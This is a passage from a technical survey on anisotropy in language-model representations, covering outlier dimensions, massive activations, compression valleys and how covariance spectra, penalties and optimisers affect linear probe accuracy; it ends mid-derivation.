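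Averaging the hidden states of each text doesn't avoid the effect either. One token displaced by 1,000 units shifts the average of a 50-token text by 20 units and that of a 100-token text by 10. If the texts differ in length, their averages still vary along the direction of that shift after centring, mostly because of length.

### Outlier dimensions

Researchers first documented the influence of single coordinates on cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 coordinates, on 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is a sum over coordinates,

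$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} ,$$

so they could work out how much each coordinate contributed to the average over 500,000 random pairs. In layer 11 of XLNet the average was 0.981, and one coordinate supplied 99.6% of it. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates supplied 97% of an average of 0.885. For word2vec, the largest contribution from any coordinate was 3%.

A large mean can produce this result without unusual variance. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084. If that coordinate had been constant, it would have pushed every cosine towards 1 without much changing which pairs were most similar, and centring would have removed this effect.

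To check whether the dominant coordinates also varied between tokens, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted those that contributed most to cosine similarity and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. After they deleted one coordinate, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% after one deletion but only 23% after three. In word2vec, they explained 99.8% after one. The dominant coordinates in the later layers of XLNet, BERT and GPT-2 therefore differed greatly between tokens, and centring alone would not have removed their effect on cosine similarity.

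As a remedy, they standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Standardising makes the coordinates' variances equal, but not necessarily the eigenvalues, as the four example points show. Whitening, which rescales along the principal directions, would make the eigenvalues equal too.

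Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in the models' word predictions. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most influenced the predictions. The dominant coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation.

### Massive activations

Position and punctuation matter in newer models too. Sun, Chen and colleagues reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a very small number of activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values barely change from one input to another.

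*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts the main test of what massive activations do. Setting them to zero severely damaged the model's performance, but replacing them with their averages over many inputs did little harm. The model therefore relies on these values being present, even if they don't vary with the input.

Near-constant values can supply most of the variance because a few tokens have them and many don't. The $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ term measures this contrast. A dominant direction of this kind mostly separates starting tokens and some punctuation from everything else. In a sample of only starting tokens, the same activations would be part of the mean, and centring would remove them.

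*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer, and links this to the layer's normalisation and weights. In later layers, the affected vectors keep nearly the same direction.

Normalisation rescales a hidden state to a standard size before the next part of the network uses it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that this turns hidden states with massive activations into almost constant vectors, which the model can use like fixed parameters. These vectors help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a very large share of the attention although they carry little meaning. The paper also reports that arranging the normalisation steps differently can suppress massive activations without removing the sinks. A very low isotropy score may therefore partly reflect where a model's designers put its normalisation.

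PR also depends on whether a researcher measures the vectors before or after normalization. In the example with 1% of tokens displaced by 1000, rescaling every vector to the same length shrinks the displacement to about 28 units, which raises PR from 1.16 to about 714. This calculation leaves out the learned scaling of each coordinate that usually follows. The next part of the network therefore receives vectors whose variance is spread much more evenly across directions than in the raw hidden states.

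### Compression in the middle layers

Several language models have hidden states with very low entropy in their middle layers, a pattern called a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace it to massive activations on the first token. They take the matrix $X$ of hidden states for a single sequence of $T$ tokens, divide each of its squared singular values by their sum, and compute the entropy of the results. This entropy is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of effective rank, except that they do not centre $X$.

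Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $M$ its squared length, and let $R$ be the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. The largest squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all unit vectors $v$, so any particular $v$ gives a lower bound. Choosing the direction of $x_0$ gives

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

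where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The total of the squared singular values is $M + R$. With $c = M/R$, the top direction's share is therefore

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1} .$$

If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the other 1,023 and perpendicular to them all, then $c$ is 9.8, $\alpha$ is zero and the top direction has at least 90.7% of the total. By the $1/s^2$ bound, the uncentred PR is at most 1.22. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least 99.9%. Centring barely helps, because it only multiplies one extreme row's contribution to the sum of squares by $1 - 1/T$.

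Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. When the length of the first token's vector jumped, entropy fell in the same layer. Layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9 across models. The jump always came at the same depth in a given model, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M. In Pythia models, the pattern appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps and persisted.

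Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which updates every token separately. In an experiment on LLaMA3-8B, removing only the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token kept that token's vector within twice the length of the others. Without the intervention, it grew to about 100 times their length. Entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. This is good evidence that one token causes the measured compression in that model. In Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, the same intervention was needed at several layers, and in some models the sinks persisted after the compression had gone.

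Gemma-7B develops the same imbalance differently. Its first token's vector is long from the start, and the other tokens' vectors shrink. In the last layers of most of the models, the other vectors grow, the length ratio falls from over 1,000 to under 10, and entropy rises again. A curve of entropy against depth can therefore mostly reflect how long one token's vector is relative to the rest.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also suggest that compression helps explain why middle layers work well for classification, but the bound doesn't support this. The bound holds even if all the other tokens are perfectly isotropic, as in the example with 1% of tokens displaced. Low entropy for the whole sequence therefore doesn't show that the vectors a classifier uses occupy fewer directions.

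### The dispute over origins

Gao and colleagues blamed anisotropy on training with rare words. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare words cannot be the whole explanation. They measured average cosine similarity in models that read characters or bytes, which should suffer much less from rare vocabulary items. All of these models had high average similarity in at least one layer, and the purely character- or byte-based ones seemed to have the highest.

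Transformers trained on speech had averages of at least 0.2 in every layer. Several vision Transformers also had high values, but ViT had low ones throughout and MiT looked isotropic. The convolutional image networks, which do not rely on self-attention, also looked isotropic, except for ResNet-50.

Godey and colleagues tested what an attention layer does before training by adding the same vector to a set of random embeddings and feeding them into an untrained BERT block. The outputs had slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the size of the shared vector. A larger shared vector also made attention sharper, concentrating more of it on a few tokens.

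Godey and colleagues then followed BERT models through training. Attention compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others, and the average query and average key gradually came to point in similar or opposite directions. This increases the size of the dot products between queries and keys, which makes sharp attention easier to produce. On this account, anisotropy is a by-product of the model learning selective attention. But they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they do not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

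Their evidence also concerns the mean more than the spectrum. They correlated average cosine similarity with the length of the mean vector, layer by layer, to test whether a shared drift explains the high cosines. Some models, including GPT-2 and two speech models, had no significant correlation, which they take as a sign that drift is not always responsible. A simpler explanation is that changes in overall vector length between layers could weaken the correlation, because doubling the length of every vector in a layer doubles the length of the mean vector but leaves the cosines the same.

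In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) find that the large models in the Pythia family are isotropic. One such family is enough to refute the claim that every Transformer must be anisotropic, and the ViT and MiT results were already evidence against it. The weaker claim that attention tends to encourage anisotropy could still be true.

An isotropic result for one set of vectors is compatible with extreme compression at another layer or with the first token included. The finding therefore need not contradict Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who report strong compression in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Studies of the same model can also differ on which layers are compressed. In Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find the compression in the middle layers, while Bernas and colleagues report an effective rank of about 204 in a middle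 layer and 2.2 in the last one. Bernas and colleagues computed effective rank from directions extracted from the feed-forward blocks' activations, pooled over many texts, so the two results do not describe the same vectors.

Bernas and colleagues also propose an explanation based on training dynamics. Common tokens' embeddings move little once training has settled, so most training examples lie close to a few typical positions. Near such a position, a curved surface is almost flat, so an example a small distance $t$ away along the surface departs from the flat approximation by only about $t^2$. The gradient for a linear layer is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so updates are proportional to $t$ along the surface and to $t^2$ perpendicular to it. Training thus strengthens the directions along which activations already vary most, and later activations depend on them even more.

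To test this, they fitted a few principal directions to activations from ten models early in training. They then measured the ratio of the gradient's strength along these directions to its strength along an equal number of perpendicular ones. Early in training the ratio was often ten or more. It usually fell later, for example from 21.3 to 2.3 in the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M.

These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because the gradient matrix has the form

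$$B = \sum_j \delta_j x_j^\top ,$$

with $x_j$ the centred activations and $\delta_j$ the error signals. Even if the error signals were random and unrelated to the activations, the expected squared size of $B$ along a direction would be proportional to the activations' variance in that direction. Principal directions would therefore receive stronger gradients whatever the training objective. The result fits a loop in which uneven activations produce uneven updates, but it does not show that the loop created the unevenness in the first place.

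### Reporting an isotropy score

Since IsoScore\* measures how much anisotropy there is but not where it lies, Bernas and colleagues locate it by removing a chosen set of directions from the gradient's covariance and seeing how much the score rises. The same method works for hidden states, and it suggests a minimum for any published score:

1. State the layer, whether the vectors come from before or after normalisation, and which tokens the sample includes. Starting tokens and punctuation need a specific mention. If the score is meant to say something about a probe, compute it on the same vectors that the probe uses.
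2. Subtract the mean, and report its length separately, next to the typical length of a vector.
3. Give the top direction's share of the variance, then the score with and without the top few directions. Without $k$ of them, the dimension in the IsoScore formula is $d - k$.

A low IsoScore can come from one dominant direction or from a spectrum that decays steeply throughout, and comparing the scores before and after removing the top direction can distinguish the two. When 1% of tokens are displaced by 1000, removing the top direction raises IsoScore from 0.0002 to 1, so the remaining spectrum is flat. Bernas and colleagues give the steeply decaying spectrum (100, 10, 1, 0.001) as an example of strong anisotropy. Removing its top direction raises the score only from 0.073 to 0.099, because the next eigenvalue then dominates.

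Repeating the calculation without the starting tokens and punctuation helps to identify the source of the dominant direction. If excluding them raises the score as much as removing the top direction does, a few tokens probably created that direction. If the score hardly changes, the direction also varies among ordinary tokens, and only a comparison with the labels can show whether removing it would reduce a probe's accuracy.

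## When the covariance spectrum can affect a linear probe

Rescaling the principal directions can make any set of representations with a full-rank covariance matrix isotropic. A linear probe without a penalty can undo this rescaling exactly, so anisotropy cannot limit the accuracy such a probe can reach. The spectrum matters in practice because researchers add penalties, stop optimisers early, work with few labelled examples and store numbers with limited precision.

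### What an unpenalised probe can undo

Suppose $x' = Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. For any weights $w$ on the original vectors, the weights $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$ on the new ones give

$$w'^\top x' = w^\top A^{-1} A x = w^\top x .$$

Every linear function of $x$ is therefore also a linear function of $x'$, and vice versa. Shifting the vectors changes only the offset $b$. Whitening, rotating and standardising the coordinates are all invertible, so none of them changes the best achievable accuracy. Deleting a direction is not invertible, so it can change that accuracy.

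When there are more examples than dimensions, the fitted probe is also unaffected. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) note in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that whitening does not change the predictions of the least-squares optimum.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, connect this invariance to a model's outputs. They consider two models that give identical output scores on every input, assuming that the final hidden states span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank. An invertible linear map then turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. Conversely, multiplying the final hidden states by any invertible $A$ and adjusting the output matrix to compensate leaves every score the same. A model's outputs therefore don't determine how isotropic its final layer is.

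Lee and Kondor also warn that some restrictions on a probe can make a property look accessible in one coordinate system but not in another. Limiting the size of the weights can have this effect, because $w$ and $(A^{-1})^\top w$ generally have different lengths.

### Prediction error and weight error

Ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with $\lambda = 0$, has to estimate its weights from a finite sample. Small eigenvalues might seem to make its predictions worse, but they don't. Assume that the examples are independent, that $\Sigma$ has full rank, and that $y = w_*^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ whatever $x$ is. For centred data, the expected squared prediction error beyond the unavoidable $\sigma^2$ is

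$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{w} - w_*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat{w} - w_*)\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{tr}\, S^{-1}\right],$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance of the whitened vectors. $\Sigma$ has dropped out. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, $S$ is usually close to the identity, so the excess error is about $\sigma^2 d/N$.

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the exact value for centred Gaussian vectors, $\sigma^2 d/(N - d - 1)$, and shows that it is at least $\sigma^2 d/(N - d + 1)$ for any distribution. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the Gaussian formula gives 4.5 for 5,000 examples, 0.69 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. These values are the same for a flat spectrum and one with $\kappa = 10^6$.

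The distribution's shape can still matter. Mourtada finds that the problem is harder when leverage is uneven, meaning that some examples have much more influence on their own fitted values than others have on theirs. The expected error can be infinite if the vectors have a positive probability of lying in a single hyperplane, because every training example might then lie in it. Both properties depend on the distribution of the whitened vectors, which the eigenvalues do not describe.

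The weights themselves are a different matter. For a given training set, with $\mu_i$ now its sample eigenvalues, the variance of the estimated weight along principal direction $i$ is $\sigma^2/(N\mu_i)$, so the total squared error in the weights is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{\mu_i} .$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the standard error of the probe's weight is 0.001 along a direction with variance 1,000 and 1 along a direction with variance 0.001. But both errors add the same amount, $\sigma^2/N$, to the prediction error, because the vectors vary so little along the second direction.

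Errors in a probe's weights matter to anyone who uses the probe's direction to change a model's behaviour. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that ordinary least squares amplifies low-variance directions that correlate with the target by chance. In a toy transformer and Llama-2-7B, they increased the ridge penalty and tested whether intervening along the probe's direction had the intended effect. As the penalty increased, the interventions became more faithful up to a point and then less faithful.

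*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which steers the properties of generated molecules, instead uses ordinary least squares for its main analysis because a ridge penalty may shrink or rotate the fitted direction. The penalty can do both, but rotating the fitted direction away from noisy low-variance directions can improve it, and the intervention results of Emneby and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does.

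### How a ridge penalty treats each direction

Along principal direction $i$, the ridge solution keeps a fixed fraction of the least-squares weight:

$$w_i^{\text{ridge}} = \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda}\, w_i^{\text{OLS}} .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression keeps 99.9% of the weight along a direction with variance 1000 and 0.1% along a direction with variance 0.001. If the spectrum is flat, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the probe's direction does not change. Arguments that isotropy is best for unknown tasks build on this uniform shrinkage.

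Two representations can therefore hold the same information and still give different ridge predictions. *GULP* (2022) defines a distance between representations as the largest gap between their best ridge predictions over all suitably scaled regression tasks.

Whether the shrinkage helps depends on what the small directions contain. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the expected squared error of each ridge weight. Multiplying it by $\mu_i$ gives that direction's share of the prediction error on the training inputs:

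$$\mu_i w_{*i}^2 \left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu_i + \lambda}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda}\right)^2 .$$

Raising $\lambda$ increases the first term, which is lost signal, and reduces the second, which is fitted noise. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for probes that keep only the leading principal components of image features. Later components can contain useful signal, but they also give the probe more directions in which to fit wrong labels.

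Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but its penalty also reduces how much the probe uses low-variance directions. The penalty's strength is easy to misread because software often sets it through $C$, which multiplies the summed loss, so a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the conversion $C = 1/(\alpha N)$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty relative to the average loss and $N$ is the number of training examples. With $C$ fixed at 1, the effective penalty shrinks as the training set grows.

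The strength of the penalty can determine whether a probe appears to work. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested the penalty on an 11-class probe with 64,000 training examples. Setting $C = 1/N$ lowered the accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418, so the paper uses $C = 1$. By the conversion above, $C = 1/N$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and $C = 1$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1/64{,}000$.

### Gradient descent and early stopping

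Gradient descent reaches the least-squares solution at a different speed in each direction. Starting from zero weights on centred data, with step size $\eta$ and half the mean squared error as the loss, the weight along direction $i$ after $k$ steps is

$$w_i(k) = \left[1 - (1 - \eta\mu_i)^k\right] w_i^{\text{OLS}} .$$

The step size $\eta$ must be below $2/\mu_1$, or the weight along the top direction diverges. With $\eta = 1/\mu_1$, that weight converges in one step, while the error along the bottom direction shrinks only by a factor of $1 - 1/\kappa$ per step. The weight along the bottom direction takes about $4.6\kappa$ steps to get within 1% of its final value, which is 4,600 steps for $\kappa = 1000$ and 4.6 million for $\kappa = 10^6$. This delay affects predictions only if they depend on the slow directions.

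A large mean causes the same problem even when the vectors vary equally in every direction. In the earlier example, the vectors have variance 1 in each direction and their mean lies 100 units along one axis. If the optimiser fits the weights and the offset together on the uncentred vectors, the condition number is about $10^8$, because changing the offset has almost the same effect as changing the weight on that axis. Even the weights in the other 767 directions would need about 46,000 steps to come within 1%, because the large mean forces a small step size. Centring the vectors removes the problem.

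Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty. With very small steps, gradient descent brings the weight along a principal direction with variance $\mu_i$ to a fraction $1 - e^{-t\mu_i}$ of its final value, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Ali and colleagues prove that, for any amount of training, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$. At $t = 1$, the weight along a direction with variance 0.001 has reached 0.1% of its final value, as it would under ridge with $\lambda = 1$. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that, for any learning-rate schedule, the stopped solution also solves a ridge problem with a separate penalty for each principal direction.

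Whitening removes the difference in learning speed between directions. Wadia and colleagues point out that this can be a disadvantage. If the high-variance directions hold signal and the low-variance ones hold noise, a probe trained on the original vectors and stopped early fits mostly signal, whereas a probe trained on whitened vectors fits signal and noise at the same time.

Solvers that estimate curvature, such as L-BFGS, depend less on $\kappa$ than plain gradient descent does. They still stop at a tolerance or an iteration limit, so on a badly scaled problem they can stop before the fit converges. Standardising the inputs often reduces this risk. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) standardise the inputs to their penalised logistic probes separately in each cross-validation fold.

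### Fewer examples than dimensions

The invariance argument compares best solutions, so it is of little use when many solutions fit the training data perfectly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) fits its probes by ordinary least squares on 1,000 tokens and tests them on another 4,000. If the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, infinitely many probes fit 1,000 training tokens exactly, and a further rule is needed to select one.

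Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the training data, and which vector is shortest depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose the only training example is one standard deviation from the mean along two directions, with variances 1000 and 0.001, so $x = (31.6,\ 0.0316)$. The shortest weights that fit its label are proportional to $x$, and 99.9999% of the prediction comes from the first direction. After whitening, the example is $(1, 1)$ and each direction contributes half of the prediction. Both probes fit the label exactly, but their predictions on new examples will differ.

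In this regime, the spectrum affects prediction error even without a penalty or early stopping. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed that two kinds of effective rank of the covariance matrix determine when the smallest-norm exact fit to noisy labels still predicts almost as well as possible. Both differ from the entropy version used so far. For such a fit to predict well, the directions that are unimportant for prediction must far outnumber the examples, so that the fitted noise can spread thinly across them.

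Some dependence on scale is also unavoidable here. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a similarity score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish representations once the width reaches the number of examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. When $N \le d$, whitening makes the training vectors perpendicular and equal in length, so it discards all information about which training examples resemble each other, even though that information is still useful.

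In classification, if a linear rule separates the training classes perfectly, unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up the separating weights always reduces the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that under gradient descent the weights then grow without limit while their direction approaches the one with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Stretching the space changes these distances and so can change the final direction. The direction converges very slowly, at a rate of about $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million would only about halve the remaining error. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that the labelled hidden states in its experiments were often nearly separable, and uses a ridge penalty to guarantee a finite solution.

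### A label in a direction with little variance

Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates. The first, $a$, is Gaussian with variance 1000. The second, $b$, is either 0.0316 or −0.0316, so its variance is 0.001. The label $y$ is the sign of $b$, 1 or −1, and the classes are equally common. The condition number is $10^6$, and PR is barely above 1.

A researcher fits a regression to 1,000 examples and classifies new ones by the sign of the prediction. Although $a$ is irrelevant, its correlation with the label in this sample will typically be about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. The table shows results calculated from the ridge formula for a chance correlation of that size. $R^2$ is the share of the label's variance that the probe explains on new data.

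| Fit | Weight on $b$ kept | $R^2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| λ = 0.001 | 50% | 0.75 | 100% |
| λ = 0.01 | 9% | 0.17 | 99.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 1% | 0.02 | 62% |
| λ = 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 51% |
| λ = 1, principal coordinates standardised | 50% | 0.75 | 100% |

Without a penalty, the probe puts a weight of 31.6 on $b$ and none on $a$, and classifies every example correctly. With $\lambda = 1$, its accuracy is barely above chance, although the vectors contain the same information.

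Shrinkage alone does not cause the errors, since halving a prediction leaves its sign unchanged. They come from the chance correlation with $a$. The unpenalised fit has no use for $a$ because $b$ explains the labels perfectly. Once the penalty suppresses $b$, the probe fits what it can with $a$, where a small weight produces a large change in the prediction. As long as $\lambda$ is far below 1000, accuracy on the original coordinates is approximately

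$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_b\sqrt{N}}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\mu_b = 0.001$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. More examples help, but with $\lambda = 1$ the probe would need about four million of them to reach 98% accuracy.

Standardising the principal coordinates gives $a$ and $b$ the same variance, so the penalty affects them equally and accuracy returns to 100%. Standardising also speeds up gradient descent. Two steps of size 1 on the standardised coordinates come within 1% of the final weights, whereas 1,000 steps of size 0.001 on the original coordinates give about the same result as $\lambda = 1$.

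Standardising the original coordinates of a hidden state, a common practice, does not always help. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives both coordinates a variance of about 500. Dividing each by its standard deviation then leaves $\kappa$ at $10^6$ and shrinks the smaller eigenvalue to 0.000002, so a probe with $\lambda = 1$ does even worse than before.

Rounding can destroy the label in the rotated version. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The label depends on which of the two rotated coordinates is larger, and they differ by only 0.045. When both are between 16 and 32, they round to the same number about 64% of the time, and no probe can recover the label for those examples. Between 128 and 256 the spacing is 1, so the XLNet coordinate with a mean of 180 would mostly take whole-number values in bfloat16. Centring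 after rounding would not restore the lost detail.

Fitting the probe can add rounding errors. Solving for the weights through $\Sigma$ in 32-bit arithmetic can produce relative errors of roughly $\kappa \times 6 \times 10^{-8}$, or 6% for $\kappa = 10^6$. Solving directly from $X$ usually produces smaller errors. Some solvers also discard singular values below a cutoff, which removes the lowest-variance directions from the probe.

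### Settings that can lower a probe's score

Low accuracy can therefore result from the penalty or the stopping rule rather than missing information. The clearest evidence comes from image models. In *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on the same frozen features using settings from different papers. MoCo v3's accuracy on ImageNet was 73.20% with its own settings and 47.84% with those of another model, DINO. The corresponding figures for MAE were 67.27% and 32.30%.

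They then added batch normalisation, which centres each coordinate and gives it unit variance. Under DINO's settings, this raised MoCo v3 to 73.10% and MAE to 67.40%. The features contained the same information before and after, so the original gaps came from how the probe was fitted. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of anisotropy, because batch normalisation also changes the overall scale of the features, and a learning rate that suits one scale can be far too small for another. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) reports strong gains from normalisation mainly for models with unscaled features, and no effect for others such as DINO.

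Language-model studies often leave this source of error open. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work trains probes on raw activations. Using the same $C$ for every layer, as *Structured but Silent* does, can also distort comparisons between layers. To make scores comparable, a study needs to tune or report:

- **The penalty.** It should choose the strength on validation data, separately for each layer and property, and say whether the number is $\lambda$, $\alpha$ or $C$. *RAPTOR* does this tuning for every combination of model, layer and concept. When it refits on the training and validation data together, it also reduces $\lambda$ to allow for the larger sample.
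- **Preprocessing.** Centring, standardising and whitening need statistics from the training data alone. Projection onto leading principal components deserves special mention because it is not invertible. *Grounding Probes* (2026) confines its probe to such components during fitting, so the probe cannot use anything outside them.
- **The optimiser.** The report should include the learning rate, the stopping rule and whether the fit converged. *Refit the Probe* allows 10,000 iterations and marks a result as failed if any layer does not converge.
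- **Sample size and precision.** The number of training examples matters relative to $d$, as does the number format of both the stored vectors and the fit.

Convergence and penalty choice need separate checks. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, tried seven values of $C$ from 0.0001 to 100 for each probe. All 840 fits converged, but 45 of the 120 selected probes used the smallest or largest value, so a value outside the range might have worked better for them.

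## The argument that isotropy is best for unknown tasks

A ridge penalty shrinks a probe's weights most along low-variance directions, which hurts only when a task depends on those directions. Someone who trains a model before knowing the tasks can't tell which directions will matter, so giving every direction the same variance looks like the safe choice. Two recent papers turn this intuition into theorems about errors in the probe's weights. Whether these results extend to the probe's predictions depends on which tasks one expects.

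### The premises

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, make the argument for image encoders. They train an encoder so that its vectors for different views of an image, such as two crops, agree with each other. The encoder could achieve this by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse, so the training loss needs a second term that rules it out. Earlier methods used heuristics to prevent collapse. Balestriero and LeCun instead start from the distribution of vectors that would best suit a later probe, which they argue is an isotropic Gaussian.

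For linear probes, the argument needs five premises:

1. The encoder has to serve tasks that nobody has specified yet.
2. In each task, the labels are a linear function of the vectors plus noise.
3. The representations under comparison contain the same information and have the same total variance, so they differ only in how that variance is spread.
4. A representation is good if a probe recovers the true weights from it accurately.
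5. Either no direction is more likely to matter than any other, or the worst possible task is what counts.

The theorems compare representations with equal total variance and equal information. Holding the variance equal is reasonable, because otherwise multiplying every vector by ten would weaken the penalty and look like an improvement. Holding the information equal is a more serious limitation. Probably the best practical reason to push an encoder towards isotropy is that it prevents collapse, since vectors that vary in every direction can't all be the same. Preventing collapse helps by preserving information, which the theorems assume both representations already have.

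### Two lemmas about weights

The first lemma concerns bias, the gap between the average fitted weights and the true weights $w_*$. For ridge regression it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{w}] - w_* = -\lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} w_* .$$

Balestriero and LeCun choose a task whose true weights lie entirely along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, $\mu_d$. The size of the bias is then

$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu_d + \lambda}\,\|w_*\| ,$$

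whereas an isotropic representation with the same total variance has the average eigenvalue $\bar{\mu}$ in place of $\mu_d$. Since $\mu_d$ is below the average whenever the eigenvalues differ, some task always has a larger bias under anisotropy. With $\lambda = 1$ and eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, the bias for this task is 67% of the true weight, against 50% for eigenvalues of 1 and 1.

But anisotropy always lowers the bias for some task. For example, the bias is only 40% if the true weights lie along the direction with variance 1.5. The lemma therefore favours isotropy only if the goal is to minimise bias on the worst task. The argument is sound by that standard, because the worst-case bias depends only on $\mu_d$, and equal eigenvalues make $\mu_d$ as large as the total variance allows. The result also holds for predictions instead of weights if the tasks have labels of equal variance. Isotropy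 then minimises the worst-case share of the label variance lost to bias, which is $\lambda^2/(\mu_d + \lambda)^2$.

The second lemma concerns the total variance of unpenalised weights, $(\sigma^2/N)\sum_i 1/\mu_i$. The function $1/\mu$ is convex, so it curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so for a fixed average eigenvalue the sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal. For eigenvalues of 1 and 1 the total variance is $2\sigma^2/N$, and for 1.5 and 0.5 it is $2.67\sigma^2/N$.

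This has little to do with accuracy, because every direction still adds the same $\sigma^2/N$ to the prediction error.

Balestriero and LeCun illustrate the lemma with a figure showing logistic regression fitted to many training sets of 100 points each. The decision boundary varies more across training sets when the points are anisotropic. But a boundary can vary a lot in regions with few points without changing many predictions, so the figure is not evidence of lower accuracy either.

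Neither lemma requires the vectors to be Gaussian, because both depend only on $\Sigma$. The Gaussian requirement comes from nonlinear probes. One such probe predicts a label by averaging the labels of all training points within a fixed radius of the query. Its bias depends on how steeply the density of points changes around the query, because a steep change puts most neighbours on one side. Balestriero and LeCun show that, for a given total variance, an isotropic Gaussian minimises the average squared steepness of the log-density. They assume that the target is equally likely to change in every direction, which is similar to the fifth premise above. Kernel regression uses a weighted average instead, and there the Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the worst-case bias, but not necessarily the bias itself.

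### Averaging over tasks

Batra and colleagues replace the worst task with an average one. They assume that the true weights have mean zero and the same variance in every direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_* w_*^\top] = \frac{R^2}{d} I ,$$

where $R^2$ is the expected squared length of $w_*$. This is a spherical prior, because rotating the weights leaves these averages unchanged. They justify it by the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the least committal distribution when nothing is known about future tasks.

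Averaging the squared bias over this prior gives

$$\frac{R^2}{d}\sum_i \frac{\lambda^2}{(\mu_i + \lambda)^2} .$$

Now let $g(\mu) = 1/(\mu + \lambda)^2$. Its second derivative is

$$g''(\mu) = \frac{6}{(\mu + \lambda)^4} ,$$

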